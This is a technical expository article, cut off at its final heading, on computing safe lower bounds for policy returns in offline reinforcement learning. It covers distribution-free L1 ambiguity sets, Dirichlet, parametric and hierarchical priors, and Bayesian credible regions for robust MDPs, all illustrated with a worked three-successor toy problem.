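# Informative priors and safe return estimates in offline reinforcement learning

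## Safe return estimates and the bound that uses no prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing sequences of actions in an environment that responds to them. A learner normally finds out what works by trying things, but in offline reinforcement learning ("batch reinforcement learning" in older papers) it has only a fixed dataset of past actions and what followed them. From this data it must produce a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, or judge a policy that someone else proposes. The usual examples are medicine, agriculture and robotics, where experiments are expensive or slow.

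A policy learned offline is first tested when it is deployed. Before then, a careful user would like a lower bound on its performance that holds with a stated confidence, such as 90% or 95%. Such bounds are easy to produce, but it is hard to get one high enough to be useful from a small dataset, so people bring in knowledge from outside the data.

### Decision processes, returns and data

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to a random next state. The probabilities of the possible next states, called transition probabilities, depend only on s and a. P denotes the full set of transition probabilities, with one distribution over next states for each state-action pair, and P* denotes the true set, which the user does not know. Most work in this area treats the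 rewards as known, so P* is the only unknown.

A policy π may go on earning rewards forever. To keep the total finite, one multiplies a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function v gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onward, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ p(s′) v(s′)

Here p(s′) is the probability of landing in s′ after the policy's action in s. The value v of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The return of the policy, ρ(π, P), is the average of v over the distribution of starting states.

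The dataset is a list of triples, each containing a state, the action taken there, and the next state. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, NeurIPS 2019) assumes only that each recorded next state came from P*. Whoever collected the data may have chosen the actions in any way.

Their paper has a toy problem small enough to work out by hand. Only one state and one action matter, and they lead to three possible successor states with true probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Of the ten transitions in the dataset, three go to the first successor, two to the second and five to the third. If the third successor is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, with no other rewards and no discounting, the return is the probability of reaching the third successor. Its true value is 0.5. The confidence level is 90%.

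The observed frequencies in this dataset match the true probabilities exactly, but only by luck. In about 38% of datasets of ten transitions, the observed share of the third successor is above 0.5, and a user who plugs the frequencies into the Bellman equation will overstate the return. The poster for Russel and Petrik's paper gives an example of such an overestimate. Eleven observations fall 4, 6 and 1 on successors worth 10, 5 and −1, so the estimated value is 6.27. The true probabilities on the poster, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), give 5.3 (the poster prints 6.3, apparently by mistake). Overestimation is worse in problems with more steps, because errors in the transition probabilities accumulate.

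### What "safe with probability 1 − δ" means

A safe return estimate is a number that lies at or below the policy's true return ρ(π, P*) with probability at least 1 − δ. At 90% confidence, δ is 0.1.

By this definition, a safe estimate can be far below the return. Russel and Petrik point out that the smallest reward divided by 1 − γ is always safe, because no policy can do worse than collect the smallest reward forever. The equivalent bound in the toy problem is 0. A method is worth running only if it can give a higher safe estimate than this bound.

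A low safe estimate is still informative to the people responsible, who can collect more data, keep the policy they already have, or look for a better model. But an estimate that is low only because the method is loose can lead them to reject a better policy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe the usual test for replacing an existing policy, which is to switch only if the new policy's worst-case return is higher than the old policy's best-case return. They construct a case with two possible environments. In the first, the new policy earns 11 and the old one earns 10. In the second, the new policy earns −9 and the old one earns −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both environments, but the test rejects it because its worst-case return of −9 is lower than the old policy's best-case return of 10.

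The probability in "with probability 1 − δ" refers to parametric uncertainty, which is ignorance of P* itself. Rewards also vary from run to run even when P* is known, but the return already averages over this variation, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls internal uncertainty. Statisticians have two ways of assigning a probability to parametric uncertainty.

In the frequentist reading, P* is fixed and the dataset is random. If we drew many datasets of the same size from the same environment and computed a bound from each, the share of bounds that are true, called the coverage, would have to be at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every possible P*, so it requires no assumption about which P* is likely.

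In the Bayesian reading, the dataset is fixed at the one the user has, and P* is random. This requires a prior, a probability distribution over transition probabilities before seeing the data. Updating it on the data gives a posterior. A bound is safe if it is true with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

Neither guarantee implies the other, but each implies an average version of the other. Suppose we draw an environment from the prior and then a dataset from that environment. A bound with coverage 1 − δ in every environment holds with probability at least 1 − δ over this joint draw, whatever the prior. Its posterior probability of holding is therefore at least 1 − δ on average over datasets, but it can be lower for a particular dataset. A bound with posterior probability 1 − δ for every dataset also holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the joint draw, so its coverage is at least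 1 − δ on average over environments drawn from the prior. Its coverage can be far lower for a particular P*, and if the prior is wrong, the user may well face such a P*.

Russel and Petrik define safety in the Bayesian sense but also use the term for a bound with a frequentist proof. This is harmless as long as the reader remembers which guarantee each bound provides.

### The percentile criterion

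With a posterior in hand, a natural aim is to choose the policy whose floor is highest. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this aim, now known as the percentile criterion:

maximise y over all policies π and numbers y, subject to Prob[ ρ(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over P drawn from the posterior. For any one policy, the best y is the δ-quantile of its return over the posterior, which is called the policy's value-at-risk. The term comes from finance, where it normally refers to randomness in the outcomes of a single known process. If the value-at-risk at δ = 0.05 is −1, there is a 5% posterior probability that the environment is one in which the policy's return is −1 or less.

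The choice of δ determines how much risk is accepted. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) explains that δ = 0.5 maximises the median return, δ = 0 maximises the worst-case return, and practitioners usually choose a small value such as 0.05. Setting δ = 0 does not work with the Dirichlet, the most common kind of prior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains that a Dirichlet posterior never completely rules out any transition distribution, so the worst case is taken over all of them and the data make no difference.

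For a single policy, the quantile is easy to approximate by drawing a thousand environments from the posterior, computing the policy's return in each, and taking the quantile of those returns. Having to choose the policy as well makes the problem difficult. Delage and Mannor proved that it is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the parameters, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

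Some special cases are easier. If the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, with a Gaussian prior, the problem becomes a standard kind of convex programme. For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet prior, Delage and Mannor maximise a second-order approximation to the expected return. The result is within order 1/√(δN) of the best percentile, where N is the smallest number of observations of any state-action pair. This bound is useful mainly when there is plenty of data, because N may be 1 or 2 in a small dataset and is 0 if any pair is missing. Russel and Petrik say the method finds good solutions but list it as offering no guarantee on the return.

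### Robust MDPs and why their values are safe

The usual way to avoid this hardness is to compute a lower bound on the quantile instead of its exact value. A robust MDP does this with an ambiguity set, which contains the transition probabilities that the user is not willing to rule out. The value of a policy is its worst return over this set.

In practice, the ambiguity set is built separately for each state s and action a. It contains every distribution over next states within some distance of a nominal one, usually the observed frequencies or an average. The policy is then evaluated under whichever of these distributions give it the lowest return. The worst case is chosen independently for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. The evaluation may therefore combine the worst case in one state with the worst case in another even when no plausible environment contains both.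 People accept this drawback because rectangular sets make computation easier. Behzadian and colleagues note that finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard for ambiguity sets in general but tractable for rectangular ones.

Rectangularity lets the worst case enter the Bellman equation one state at a time. The robust update of a value function v under policy π is

(T̂v)(s) = the minimum, over all p in the set for s and π(s), of r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ p(s′) v(s′)

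If T̂ is applied repeatedly to any v, the values converge to a fixed point v̂, the robust value function. The robust return is the average of v̂ over the starting states. With a maximum over actions in front of the minimum, the same iteration searches for a good policy rather than evaluating a given one.

So far this is only a pessimistic calculation. What makes it a bound on the true return is a lemma in the preprint of *Beyond Confidence Regions*, which has the names in the other order and one of them spelt differently: Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. Write T for the ordinary Bellman update under P*, so that the true value function satisfies v = Tv. The lemma states that if T̂v̂ ≤ Tv̂ in every state, then v̂ ≤ v in every state. The proof is short. Since v̂ = T̂v̂ and v = Tv,

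v̂ − v = T̂v̂ − Tv ≤ Tv̂ − Tv = γM(v̂ − v)

where M is the matrix of true transition probabilities under the policy. The inequality is the lemma's assumption, and the rewards cancel in the last step because they are the same on both sides. M has no negative entries, so one can feed the inequality back into itself and get v̂ − v ≤ γ^k M^k (v̂ − v) for every k. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as k grows. Hence v̂ − v ≤ 0. (In the toy problem there is no discounting, but the process ends after one step and the conclusion is immediate.)

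The assumption concerns only v̂. In each state, the average of v̂ under the distribution the opponent picks must be no higher than its average under the true distribution. The simplest way to ensure this is to make every piece of the ambiguity set large enough to contain the true distribution. The opponent could then pick the true distribution, so it will never pick one that gives a higher average. The lemma doesn't require the set to contain the true distribution, however, and methods that fit the set to the value function make use of this freedom.

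On the frequentist reading, it does have one merit. If every piece contains the truth, the lower bound holds for all policies simultaneously, so a user can search for the policy with the highest bound and still rely on that bound. Frequentist bounds that hold for each policy separately may fail to hold after that search, because choosing the highest favours policies whose bounds came out too high by accident. This problem does not arise on the Bayesian reading. The dataset is fixed, so the search always ends at the same policy, and a bound that holds with posterior probability 1 − δ for each policy also does so for that one. Petrik and Russell therefore call a lower bound for all policies at once unnecessary in the Bayesian setting.

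Any of the SA pieces might fail to contain its part of P. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), so allowing each piece a failure probability of δ/(SA) keeps the total at most δ. Behzadian and colleagues later showed that this division is convenient but not necessary, because any set, rectangular or not, gives a safe estimate if it contains the whole of P with probability 1 − δ.

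### A set built from counts alone

How large must the pieces be if the user has no prior? Let n be the number of recorded transitions from a given state and action, and p̂ the observed frequencies of the next states. The distribution-free set contains every distribution p whose L1 distance from p̂, meaning the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, is at most

ψ = √( (2/n) · log( S·A·2^S / δ ) )

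with log the natural logarithm. Petrik and colleagues obtain this radius from an inequality that Weissman and co-authors published in 2003. Petrik and Russell give an elementary proof, and from it one can see what each term is doing.

The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest amount by which one exceeds the other on any subset of the next states. So p̂ can be at distance ψ from the truth only if, for some subset, the observed share is too high by ψ/2. For a subset fixed in advance, the observed share is an average of n zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such averages stray from their mean, bounds the chance of an excess of ψ/2 by exp(−nψ²/2), and the factor 2/n comes from this exponent. The union bound over the 2^S − 2 subsets that are neither empty nor the full set of states multiplies the chance by 2^S − 2, which the formula rounds up to 2^S.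 Setting the product equal to δ/(SA), this pair's share of δ, and solving for ψ gives the formula.

None of this depends on the environment or on which policy gathered the data. If a state-action pair never occurs in the dataset, then n = 0, the radius is infinite, and the opponent can send the policy to any state.

Only state-action pairs with uncertain transitions need a share of δ. Petrik and colleagues use this in a problem about buying and selling energy with a battery. The problem has 1,000 pairs, but the physics of charging is well understood, so they only need to estimate how prices move among 10 levels.

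In the toy problem, only one state-action pair is uncertain, so SA becomes 1 and the radius is √(0.2 · log 80), about 0.94. The opponent moves probability from the third successor to the other two. Each unit moved counts twice in the L1 distance, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the opponent can move at most half the radius, about 0.47. The bound is 0.5 − 0.47, or about 0.03.

The guarantee is barely above 0, the bound available without any data, even though the data matched the truth perfectly and the true return is 0.5. Treating all three states of the original problem as uncertain raises the radius to 1.05 and lowers the bound to exactly 0.

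Some of this is waste, and the problem is small enough to measure it. The bound is false only when it exceeds 0.5, which requires all ten observations to fall on the third successor. That happens in one dataset out of 1,024, so the coverage is 99.9% when the user asked for 90%. The failure rate is at most about 0.3%, whatever the true probability of the third successor.

Some of the looseness comes from guarding against every subset of successors, rather than from the absence of a prior. If the user decides before seeing the data that only the third successor matters, the bound has to cover only one subset. Hoeffding's inequality then allows an error of 0.34, which gives a bound of 0.16, and an exact binomial calculation raises the bound to 0.27. Neither number uses a prior. In a real MDP, however, the successors' values come out of the same calculation as the bound and so depend on the data.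 The L1 set covers every subset to account for this dependence.

### Why more states make it worse

The logarithm in the radius splits into S · log 2 plus log(SA/δ). With more than a few states, the first term dominates, and the radius grows like the square root of S. (The preprint by Petrik and Russell gives linear growth, which the published version corrects.) To hold the radius fixed, n must grow in proportion to S for each state-action pair. Since the number of pairs also grows with S, the dataset must grow roughly with S².

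No two distributions are more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so a radius of 2 admits every distribution. With ten observations, one uncertain pair and 90% confidence, the radius reaches 2 at 26 states. Computational Sustainability's *Approximately Optimal Planning for Invasive Species Management*, a blog post on managing ecosystems, describes how the square root makes the intervals very wide in such problems, because the state has to describe a whole landscape and the number of states is exponentially large.

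One escape is to assume something about the values. Petrik and Russell consider the case where the user knows in advance how the states rank, from most to least valuable. They mention inventory, where having more stock never lowers the value, and medicine, where a worse state of health never raises it. An opponent facing a known ranking has only one sensible strategy, which is to shift probability from the top of the ranking toward the bottom. To limit the damage, it is enough to control the total probability of the worst state, of the two worst, of the three worst, and so on. That makes about S subsets where there were 2^S, and the radius becomes

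ψ = √( (2/n) · log( S²·A / δ ) )

The table shows how many observations of a single uncertain pair each formula needs for a radius of 0.2 at 90% confidence. In the toy problem, this radius would reduce the user's return by 0.1.

| Number of states | Observations needed, general set | Observations needed, known ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 220 | 171 |
| 10 | 462 | 231 |
| 100 | 3,581 | 346 |
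| 1,000 | 34,773 | 461 |

The difference is small for the toy problem, where the radius falls from 0.94 to 0.82 and the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.09, but it is huge for large problems.

The smaller set may not contain the true distribution with the stated confidence. It is safe only for value functions that respect the ranking, so the algorithm has to enforce the ranking while it computes. Russel and Petrik use the set in their experiments even where the ranking fails, to see how much a tighter inequality could help at best, and they do not offer the resulting numbers as guarantees.

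In the same experiments, Russel and Petrik also treat a next state as impossible if it never follows the given state and action in the dataset. In many real problems an action can lead to only a few states, and without a rule like this the opponent could send the policy to a disastrous state that has never been observed to follow. The rule changes nothing in the toy problem, because all three next states occur in the data.

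They describe the rule as inspired by *PAC Optimal MDP Planning with Application to Invasive Species Management* (Taleghan, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), which proves that its own improved confidence interval is sound. The original idea is more careful than the rule, which sets the total probability of all unvisited states to zero. The original uses the Good-Turing estimator, which estimates the total probability of unseen outcomes from the number of outcomes seen exactly once. As *Computational Sustainability* explains, this puts an upper limit on the total probability of the unvisited states.

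The rule assumes that successors missing from the data have zero probability, which can be false. If the true probabilities in the toy problem are (0.03, 0.02, 0.95), all ten observations fall on the third successor in about 60% of datasets. The rule then shrinks the ambiguity set to a single point and gives a bound of 1, above the true return of 0.95. The bound has a nominal confidence of 90% but is true in only about 40% of datasets. Without the rule, the same ten observations give a bound of 0.53, which is low but correct.

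## How knowledge of the dynamics is written as a prior

With ten observations and no prior, the user in the toy problem can guarantee a return of only 0.03, although the true return is 0.5. A user who knows something about the environment beyond what those observations show can write that knowledge as a prior over transition probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each candidate set of transition probabilities P is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the dataset under P.

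The simplest prior is a list of candidate transition models. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) starts from such a list and gives each model equal probability. Suppose the user in the toy problem has two candidates, the true probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and an alternative, (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The observed counts of 3, 2 and 5 match the true candidate exactly, but they are only 2.5 times as likely under it as under the alternative, so its probability rises from 50% to just 72%. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the prior. A model that is not on the list keeps probability zero, however much data arrive.

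### Dirichlet priors

Most users cannot list the candidates, so they need a prior that covers every possible distribution over next states. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter α(s′) for each next state s′, and its density at a distribution p is proportional to the product, over all next states, of

p(s′)^(α(s′) − 1)

If the data contain n(s′) transitions to each state s′, their probability is the product of the terms p(s′)^n(s′). Multiplying this product by the Dirichlet prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet, with parameters α(s′) + n(s′). People call the prior parameters α(s′) pseudo-counts because they have the same effect as transitions observed before the dataset began.

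The sum of the parameters, k, is the prior strength. Write m for the prior mean, which is α(s′)/k for each next state, and p̂ for the observed frequencies of n transitions. The posterior mean is then

k/(k + n) · m(s′) + n/(k + n) · p̂(s′)

A prior of strength 20 has twice the weight of ten observations, and it takes 180 observations to reduce its share to 10%.

An MDP needs one such prior for every state-action pair. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that people commonly treat the pairs as independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple but means that observing one pair has no effect on the others. If a pair never occurs in the dataset, its posterior is its prior. The distribution-free set had an infinite radius for such a pair, while the Bayesian calculation gives a finite answer that depends entirely on the prior the user chose.

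Here are three priors for the toy problem, each combined with the observed counts (3, 2, 5). The means and standard deviations are for the third successor's probability, which equals the return.

| Prior | Strength | Prior mean | Posterior | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33 | (4, 3, 6) | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Accurate (6, 4, 10) | 20 | 0.50 | (9, 6, 15) | 0.50 | 0.09 |
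| Wrong (4, 2, 14) | 20 | 0.70 | (7, 4, 19) | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The accurate prior is like a log of twenty transitions from another site with the same probabilities. The wrong prior is like a log from a site that the user believes to be similar but where the third successor is more common. Under the wrong prior, there is only a 3% probability that the third successor's share is 0.5 or less.

The wrong prior produces a posterior just as narrow as the accurate prior does. The width depends mainly on the total count, which is 30 in both cases, and a Dirichlet posterior does not widen when the data conflict with the prior. A user therefore cannot tell from the posterior alone that the prior is wrong.

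### The strength hidden in a uniform prior

With all parameters equal to 1, every distribution over next states has the same prior density. Petrik and Russell use this prior in the experiments they label uninformative, but it counts for as many observations as there are states. In the toy problem, that is three observations, a weight of 23%. With 50 states and ten observations, the prior has a weight of 50/60, or 83%.

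Suppose an action led to the same disastrous state in all ten recorded attempts. Under the uniform prior over 50 states, the posterior mean probability of that state is 11/60, or about 18%. A user who chose this prior to avoid making assumptions would therefore estimate that the action avoids disaster about four times out of five.

People can use the same prior without calling it one. Many add 1 to every count before computing frequencies, so that no transition gets probability zero. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) points out that this smoothing amounts to taking the posterior mean under a uniform prior. Its successor, *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), adds 0.001 instead, which cuts the prior's strength from 25 to 0.025 in a problem with 25 states.

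The Jeffreys prior, a standard default, sets every Dirichlet parameter to 1/2, so it counts for half as many observations as there are states. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) recommends a prior whose weight on each outcome is negligible compared with the data. For instance, setting every parameter to 1/S, where S is the number of states, gives the whole prior the weight of one observation.

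Even thin priors strongly favor certain numbers of successors per action, though. This number can be measured with entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution is spread. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy. With 50 states, the uniform prior puts almost all its probability on numbers between about 28 and 38. Under the 1/S prior, the expected number is two or three. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes the Jeffreys prior, too, as highly informative about entropy. It proposes mixing priors with different parameters so that the implied prior on entropy is flat, but cautions in a footnote that even this does not make the prior objective.

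There may be no prior that is neutral for every purpose. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, start from the known result that the best default prior typically depends on which quantity one wants to estimate, and they look for a reasonable compromise. In offline reinforcement learning that quantity is a return, so it is advisable to work out what a proposed prior implies about the return before adding any data.

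### Parametric models

A Dirichlet prior treats next states as unrelated labels. Often the user knows a mechanism that connects them, in which a few unknown parameters determine all the transition probabilities.

Petrik and Russell give an example from inventory control. The states are stock levels from 1 to 5, the current stock is 5, and the shop orders nothing, so the next stock level is 5 minus the demand. Demand is normal with a known standard deviation σ of 1 and an unknown mean μ. The prior on μ is also normal, with mean 3. The posterior on μ is then normal again, and its mean is a weighted average of the same form as before:

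(k · prior mean + n · average observed demand) / (k + n)

Here k is σ² divided by the variance of the prior. A prior on μ with a standard deviation of 0.5 has the same weight as four observations.

Each value of μ drawn from the posterior determines the transition probabilities to the possible stock levels. With demand rounded to whole units, μ = 3 makes level 2 the most likely, at 38%, followed by level 1 at 31% and level 3 at 24%. With μ = 2, level 3 is the most likely. Repeating the calculation for many draws of μ gives a sample from the posterior over transition probabilities.

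The gain is larger in a full inventory problem than in this example, which has only one state-action pair. The demand distribution is the same at every stock level and after every order, so each day of sales gives information about every transition, including those from stock levels the shop has never had.

Petrik and Russell's second example is the population of a species that a manager wants to control. The population N grows to λN in the next period, up to the carrying capacity of the environment. The growth rate λ is an average rate plus random noise, minus the effect of any treatment the manager applies. In that effect, one coefficient multiplies the population and another multiplies the square of its excess over a threshold. The manager sees only a noisy estimate of the population, which they divide into 20 levels. With two actions, there are 40 state-action pairs, each with 20 possible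 successors. A separate distribution for each pair would require 760 free parameters in total, and uniform Dirichlet priors on these distributions would carry the weight of 800 observations. Petrik and Russell instead place normal priors on a few quantities in the growth model.

Enough data will correct a Dirichlet prior with no zeros, however wrong it was at first, but not a parametric model that assumes the wrong mechanism. If real demand has two peaks, no value of μ makes a normal curve match it. More data only narrow the posterior around the best-fitting normal curve, so the user becomes more confident in wrong transition probabilities.

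### Sharing information between states

Sometimes the user doesn't know the mechanism behind the dynamics but believes that certain states behave alike. The crudest way to use this belief is to give those states the same transition parameters, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* calls parameter tying. In the Chain, the survey's standard test problem, five states are arranged in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.8 and returns to the start with probability 0.2, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. Someone who knows that each action behaves the same way in all five states has to estimate only two unknowns instead of ten, with five times as much data for each.

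Tying requires someone to write down the groups by hand, and it treats similar states as identical. The survey remarks that groups coarser than the truth may still be preferable, because they reduce the variance of the estimates, though they add some bias. That bias is a bigger problem for a lower bound, because if the groups mix good states with bad ones, the estimates for the bad ones will be too high.

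A hierarchical model estimates from the data how similar the states' dynamics are. Each state has its own distribution over next states, drawn from a Dirichlet with mean m and strength k. Both m and k are unknown and have their own priors, whereas in the simple Dirichlet prior the user chose them. If the well-observed states are similar, the posterior for k moves to high values, and the estimate for a state with two or three observations comes mostly from the other states. If they differ, k stays low and each state's estimate depends mainly on its own data.

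*Hierarchical Absorbing Markov Chain Models for Pooling Sparse Combat Sequence Data* (2026) applies this idea to groups of sequences rather than to states. Each group has its own transition probabilities, and the Dirichlet priors on corresponding rows are linked across groups. Two parameters per row control how much the groups share. The paper reports that sparsity is still a problem once the data are split by group. The survey describes a similar approach for related tasks, in which the learner assumes the tasks fall into an unknown number of classes and estimates that number along with the parameters of each class.

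Adding counts no longer gives the posterior in such models. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the unknown parameters that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Software such as JAGS and Stan runs the walk for a model that the user specifies. Petrik and Russell's methods work with any model that yields posterior samples efficiently. They draw 1,000 samples for each state-action pair.

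In a hierarchical or parametric posterior, the transition probabilities of different states are correlated. A rectangular ambiguity set ignores these correlations, so the user still benefits from the narrower posterior for each state-action pair, but the set includes implausible combinations across pairs.

### Ruling transitions out

The most reliable knowledge of the dynamics is often which transitions are impossible. For example, a machine does not repair itself, and a robot cannot cross a warehouse in one step. The user encodes this knowledge in a Dirichlet prior by giving parameters only to the possible successor states. If only 3 of 50 states can follow an action, the strength of the uniform prior falls from 50 to 3, and its weight in the posterior mean after ten observations falls from 83% to 23%.

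Knowing which successors are possible helps even a user who wants no prior. With 50 possible successors and ten observations of one uncertain state-action pair, the distribution-free radius at 90% confidence is 2.7, which admits every distribution. With three possible successors, as in the toy problem, the radius is 0.94. This restriction keeps the frequentist guarantee if it is true, because it comes from outside the data, unlike the rule that treats every unobserved successor as impossible.

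A user may also know which parts of the state influence which others. If ten yes-or-no variables describe the state, there are 1,024 states, and a full table of transition probabilities has about a million free entries for each action. Only 40 numbers per action are needed if each variable's next value depends on just two of the current ones and the variables change independently given the current state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* calls such problems factored MDPs. It also describes a method by Ross and Pineau for problems where the graph of influences is unknown. The method keeps a posterior over both the graphs and the probabilities, and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to move between graphs. In some domains, this was more efficient than estimating only the probabilities with a known graph.

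If the prior gives a transition zero probability, no amount of data can change that. If such a transition appears in the data, the dataset has probability zero under every model the prior allows, so the posterior is undefined, which at least alerts the user to the error. Wrongly forbidding a rare, harmful transition is more dangerous, because a small dataset probably won't contain it.

### Simulators and pretrained models

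Engineers often have a roughly accurate simulator. To turn it into a Dirichlet prior, they can run it many times from each state and action and count the successors. The simulated proportions set the prior's mean, but the user must choose its strength by rescaling the counts, since 10,000 simulated transitions would outweigh ten real ones. For example, a simulator that produces the three successors in the proportions 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 gives the toy problem's accurate prior if the user weights it as twenty observations.

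For continuous systems, *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) uses a simulator as the prior for a neural network that predicts how a system moves. One test has a remote-controlled car park in reverse. The basic prior is a simple kinematic model that leaves out tyre forces. In the offline version of the test, the researchers collected driving data by hand, fitted the network, and trained a policy on its predictions. The prior helped most when there was little data. With a more detailed simulator as the prior, the method matched a comparison method that had five times as much data. These results concern the policy's performance and do not show that a lower bound computed from the same posterior would hold.

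The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) suggests taking the prior from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data about how environments behave, but does not test this experimentally. It also notes that exact posteriors over MDPs are usually intractable, so people train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It would be hard to say how many observations a prior from a foundation model is equivalent to.

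### What an expert's choices reveal

Many offline datasets record the decisions of experts, such as doctors. These decisions carry information about the actions the experts avoided, for which the datasets have no transitions.

Suppose the state in the toy problem has a second action that never occurs in the data, and both actions start from the flat prior. The estimated chance of reaching the valuable third successor is 0.46 for the recorded action and 0.33 for the other. The user then learns that the recorded choices came from an expert who always picks the better action. This rules out every environment in which the second action is better, which together held about 31% of the posterior probability. The estimates change to 0.49 for the recorded action and 0.21 for the other.

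Benac and colleagues develop this idea for problems with many states. They assume known rewards and a near-optimal expert. The value of an action is the return from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Under the true dynamics, the actions that the expert takes in a state must have values within ε of each other, for an ε that the user chooses, and every action that the expert never takes there must be worse by at least ε. The posterior keeps only transition probabilities that satisfy these constraints.

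The 2023 version of the method drew samples from the ordinary Dirichlet posterior and discarded those that broke a constraint, which in larger problems is nearly all of them. The later version uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the sample through the space of transition probabilities like a particle with momentum. The particle bounces when it hits a constraint, and the rejection rate falls to between 20% and 60%. Sampling is still slow because every step requires solving the MDP again. In a grid world with 25 states, it took about four hours, compared with nine seconds for the ordinary posterior.

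The constraints improved decisions. The share of states in which the resulting policy chose a near-optimal action rose from 38% to 78% in the grid world, with 75 recorded transitions per dataset, and from 30% to 75% in ten randomly generated environments. On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it rose from 51% to 100%, but the method largely guarantees this result because it accepts only samples in which the clinicians' recorded actions are near-optimal. The advantage was less reliable when the reward function changed. In the random environments, the constrained posterior then found near-optimal actions in 38% of states, compared with 46% for simple smoothed frequencies.

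A safe return estimate depends more on accurate transition probabilities than on the ranking of actions, and the constraints hardly improved the estimated probabilities. Their total distance from the true probabilities averaged 159 with the constraints and 160 without them in the grid world, and 123 and 127 in the random environments. In the toy problem, the assumption about the expert raised the estimate for the recorded action from 0.46 to 0.49 without any new transitions. If the expert was mediocre, this increase in the return estimate is unjustified.

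## Turning a posterior into a credible region and a bound

A robust MDP needs an ambiguity set, and a natural way to get one from a posterior over environments is to use a credible region, a set that holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. Petrik and Russell build a credible region with the same L1 shape as the distribution-free set. It differs only in its centre and radius, which are computed from posterior samples rather than from an inequality.

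### The algorithm

For each state s and action a:

1. Draw m distributions over next states from the posterior.
2. Average them. The average p̄ is the centre of the set.
3. Compute the L1 distance from every sample to p̄, and sort the distances.
4. Take as the radius ψ the smallest distance that leaves less than a share δ/(SA) of the samples outside.

The last step is to solve the robust MDP with these sets. This takes little compute for L1 sets, because moving ψ/2 of probability from the most valuable successors to the least valuable one gives the worst case.

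The same procedure works for other measures of distance, without anyone having to prove a new inequality.

The published pseudocode takes the 1 − δ quantile of the distances, so the user has to call it with δ/(SA) in place of δ. With 40 independent state-action pairs and δ = 0.1, a user who forgets this gets a region that contains all of P* with a posterior probability of 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

### Why the bound is safe

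The theorem is that, given the dataset, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the robust value function v̂ is at or below the true value function v for all policies π and all states simultaneously. The robust return of the policy obtained by solving the robust MDP is therefore a safe return estimate.

The radius is chosen so that the true distribution for a given state and action lies outside its set with posterior probability at most δ/(SA). There are SA sets, so by the union bound the posterior probability that any of them excludes its true distribution is at most δ. If every set contains its true distribution, the lemma from the distribution-free case gives v̂ ≤ v.

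Whether every set contains its true value does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds for all policies at once, as in the distribution-free case, which is more than a Bayesian user needs.

The result is loose mainly because all the sets must hold at once. The union bound adds almost no looseness when the posteriors are independent. In the example with 40 pairs, each set misses with probability 0.0025, so all 40 hold with probability 0.9975^40, or 90.5%, where the user asked for 90%.

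The union bound is more conservative than necessary when the posteriors are correlated. In the inventory model, one unknown mean demand determines every transition, so the sets tend to fail together, but the union bound adds their failure probabilities as if no two could fail at once. Behzadian and colleagues call the method impractical for large numbers of states and actions for this reason. Their safety theorem would allow a remedy that they do not implement, which is to draw whole environments from the posterior and scale all the radii together until a share 1 − δ of the environments lie inside the sets for every state and action.

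### The sampling error

The proof treats the radius as exact, but the algorithm estimates it from samples. Petrik and Russell assume enough samples to make the sampling error negligible and do not analyze it. Behzadian and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

When δ/(SA) is small, this error may not be negligible. In Petrik and Russell's population problem, with 40 state-action pairs, 1,000 samples per pair and 90% confidence, the permitted share is 0.0025, so the algorithm leaves out two samples and uses the third-largest distance as the radius. An estimate based on so few samples is noisy. If the samples are independent, this radius has a 54% chance of being smaller than the exact one. With 1,000 pairs, the permitted share is one in 10,000, and 1,000 samples are too few to locate that quantile.

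The remedy takes more computing time but no more data. With 100,000 samples, the credible region for each pair in the population problem would leave out about 250, and the relative error in the share left out would typically be around 6%. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples are correlated, so the user needs more of them for the same precision.

### The bound in the toy problem

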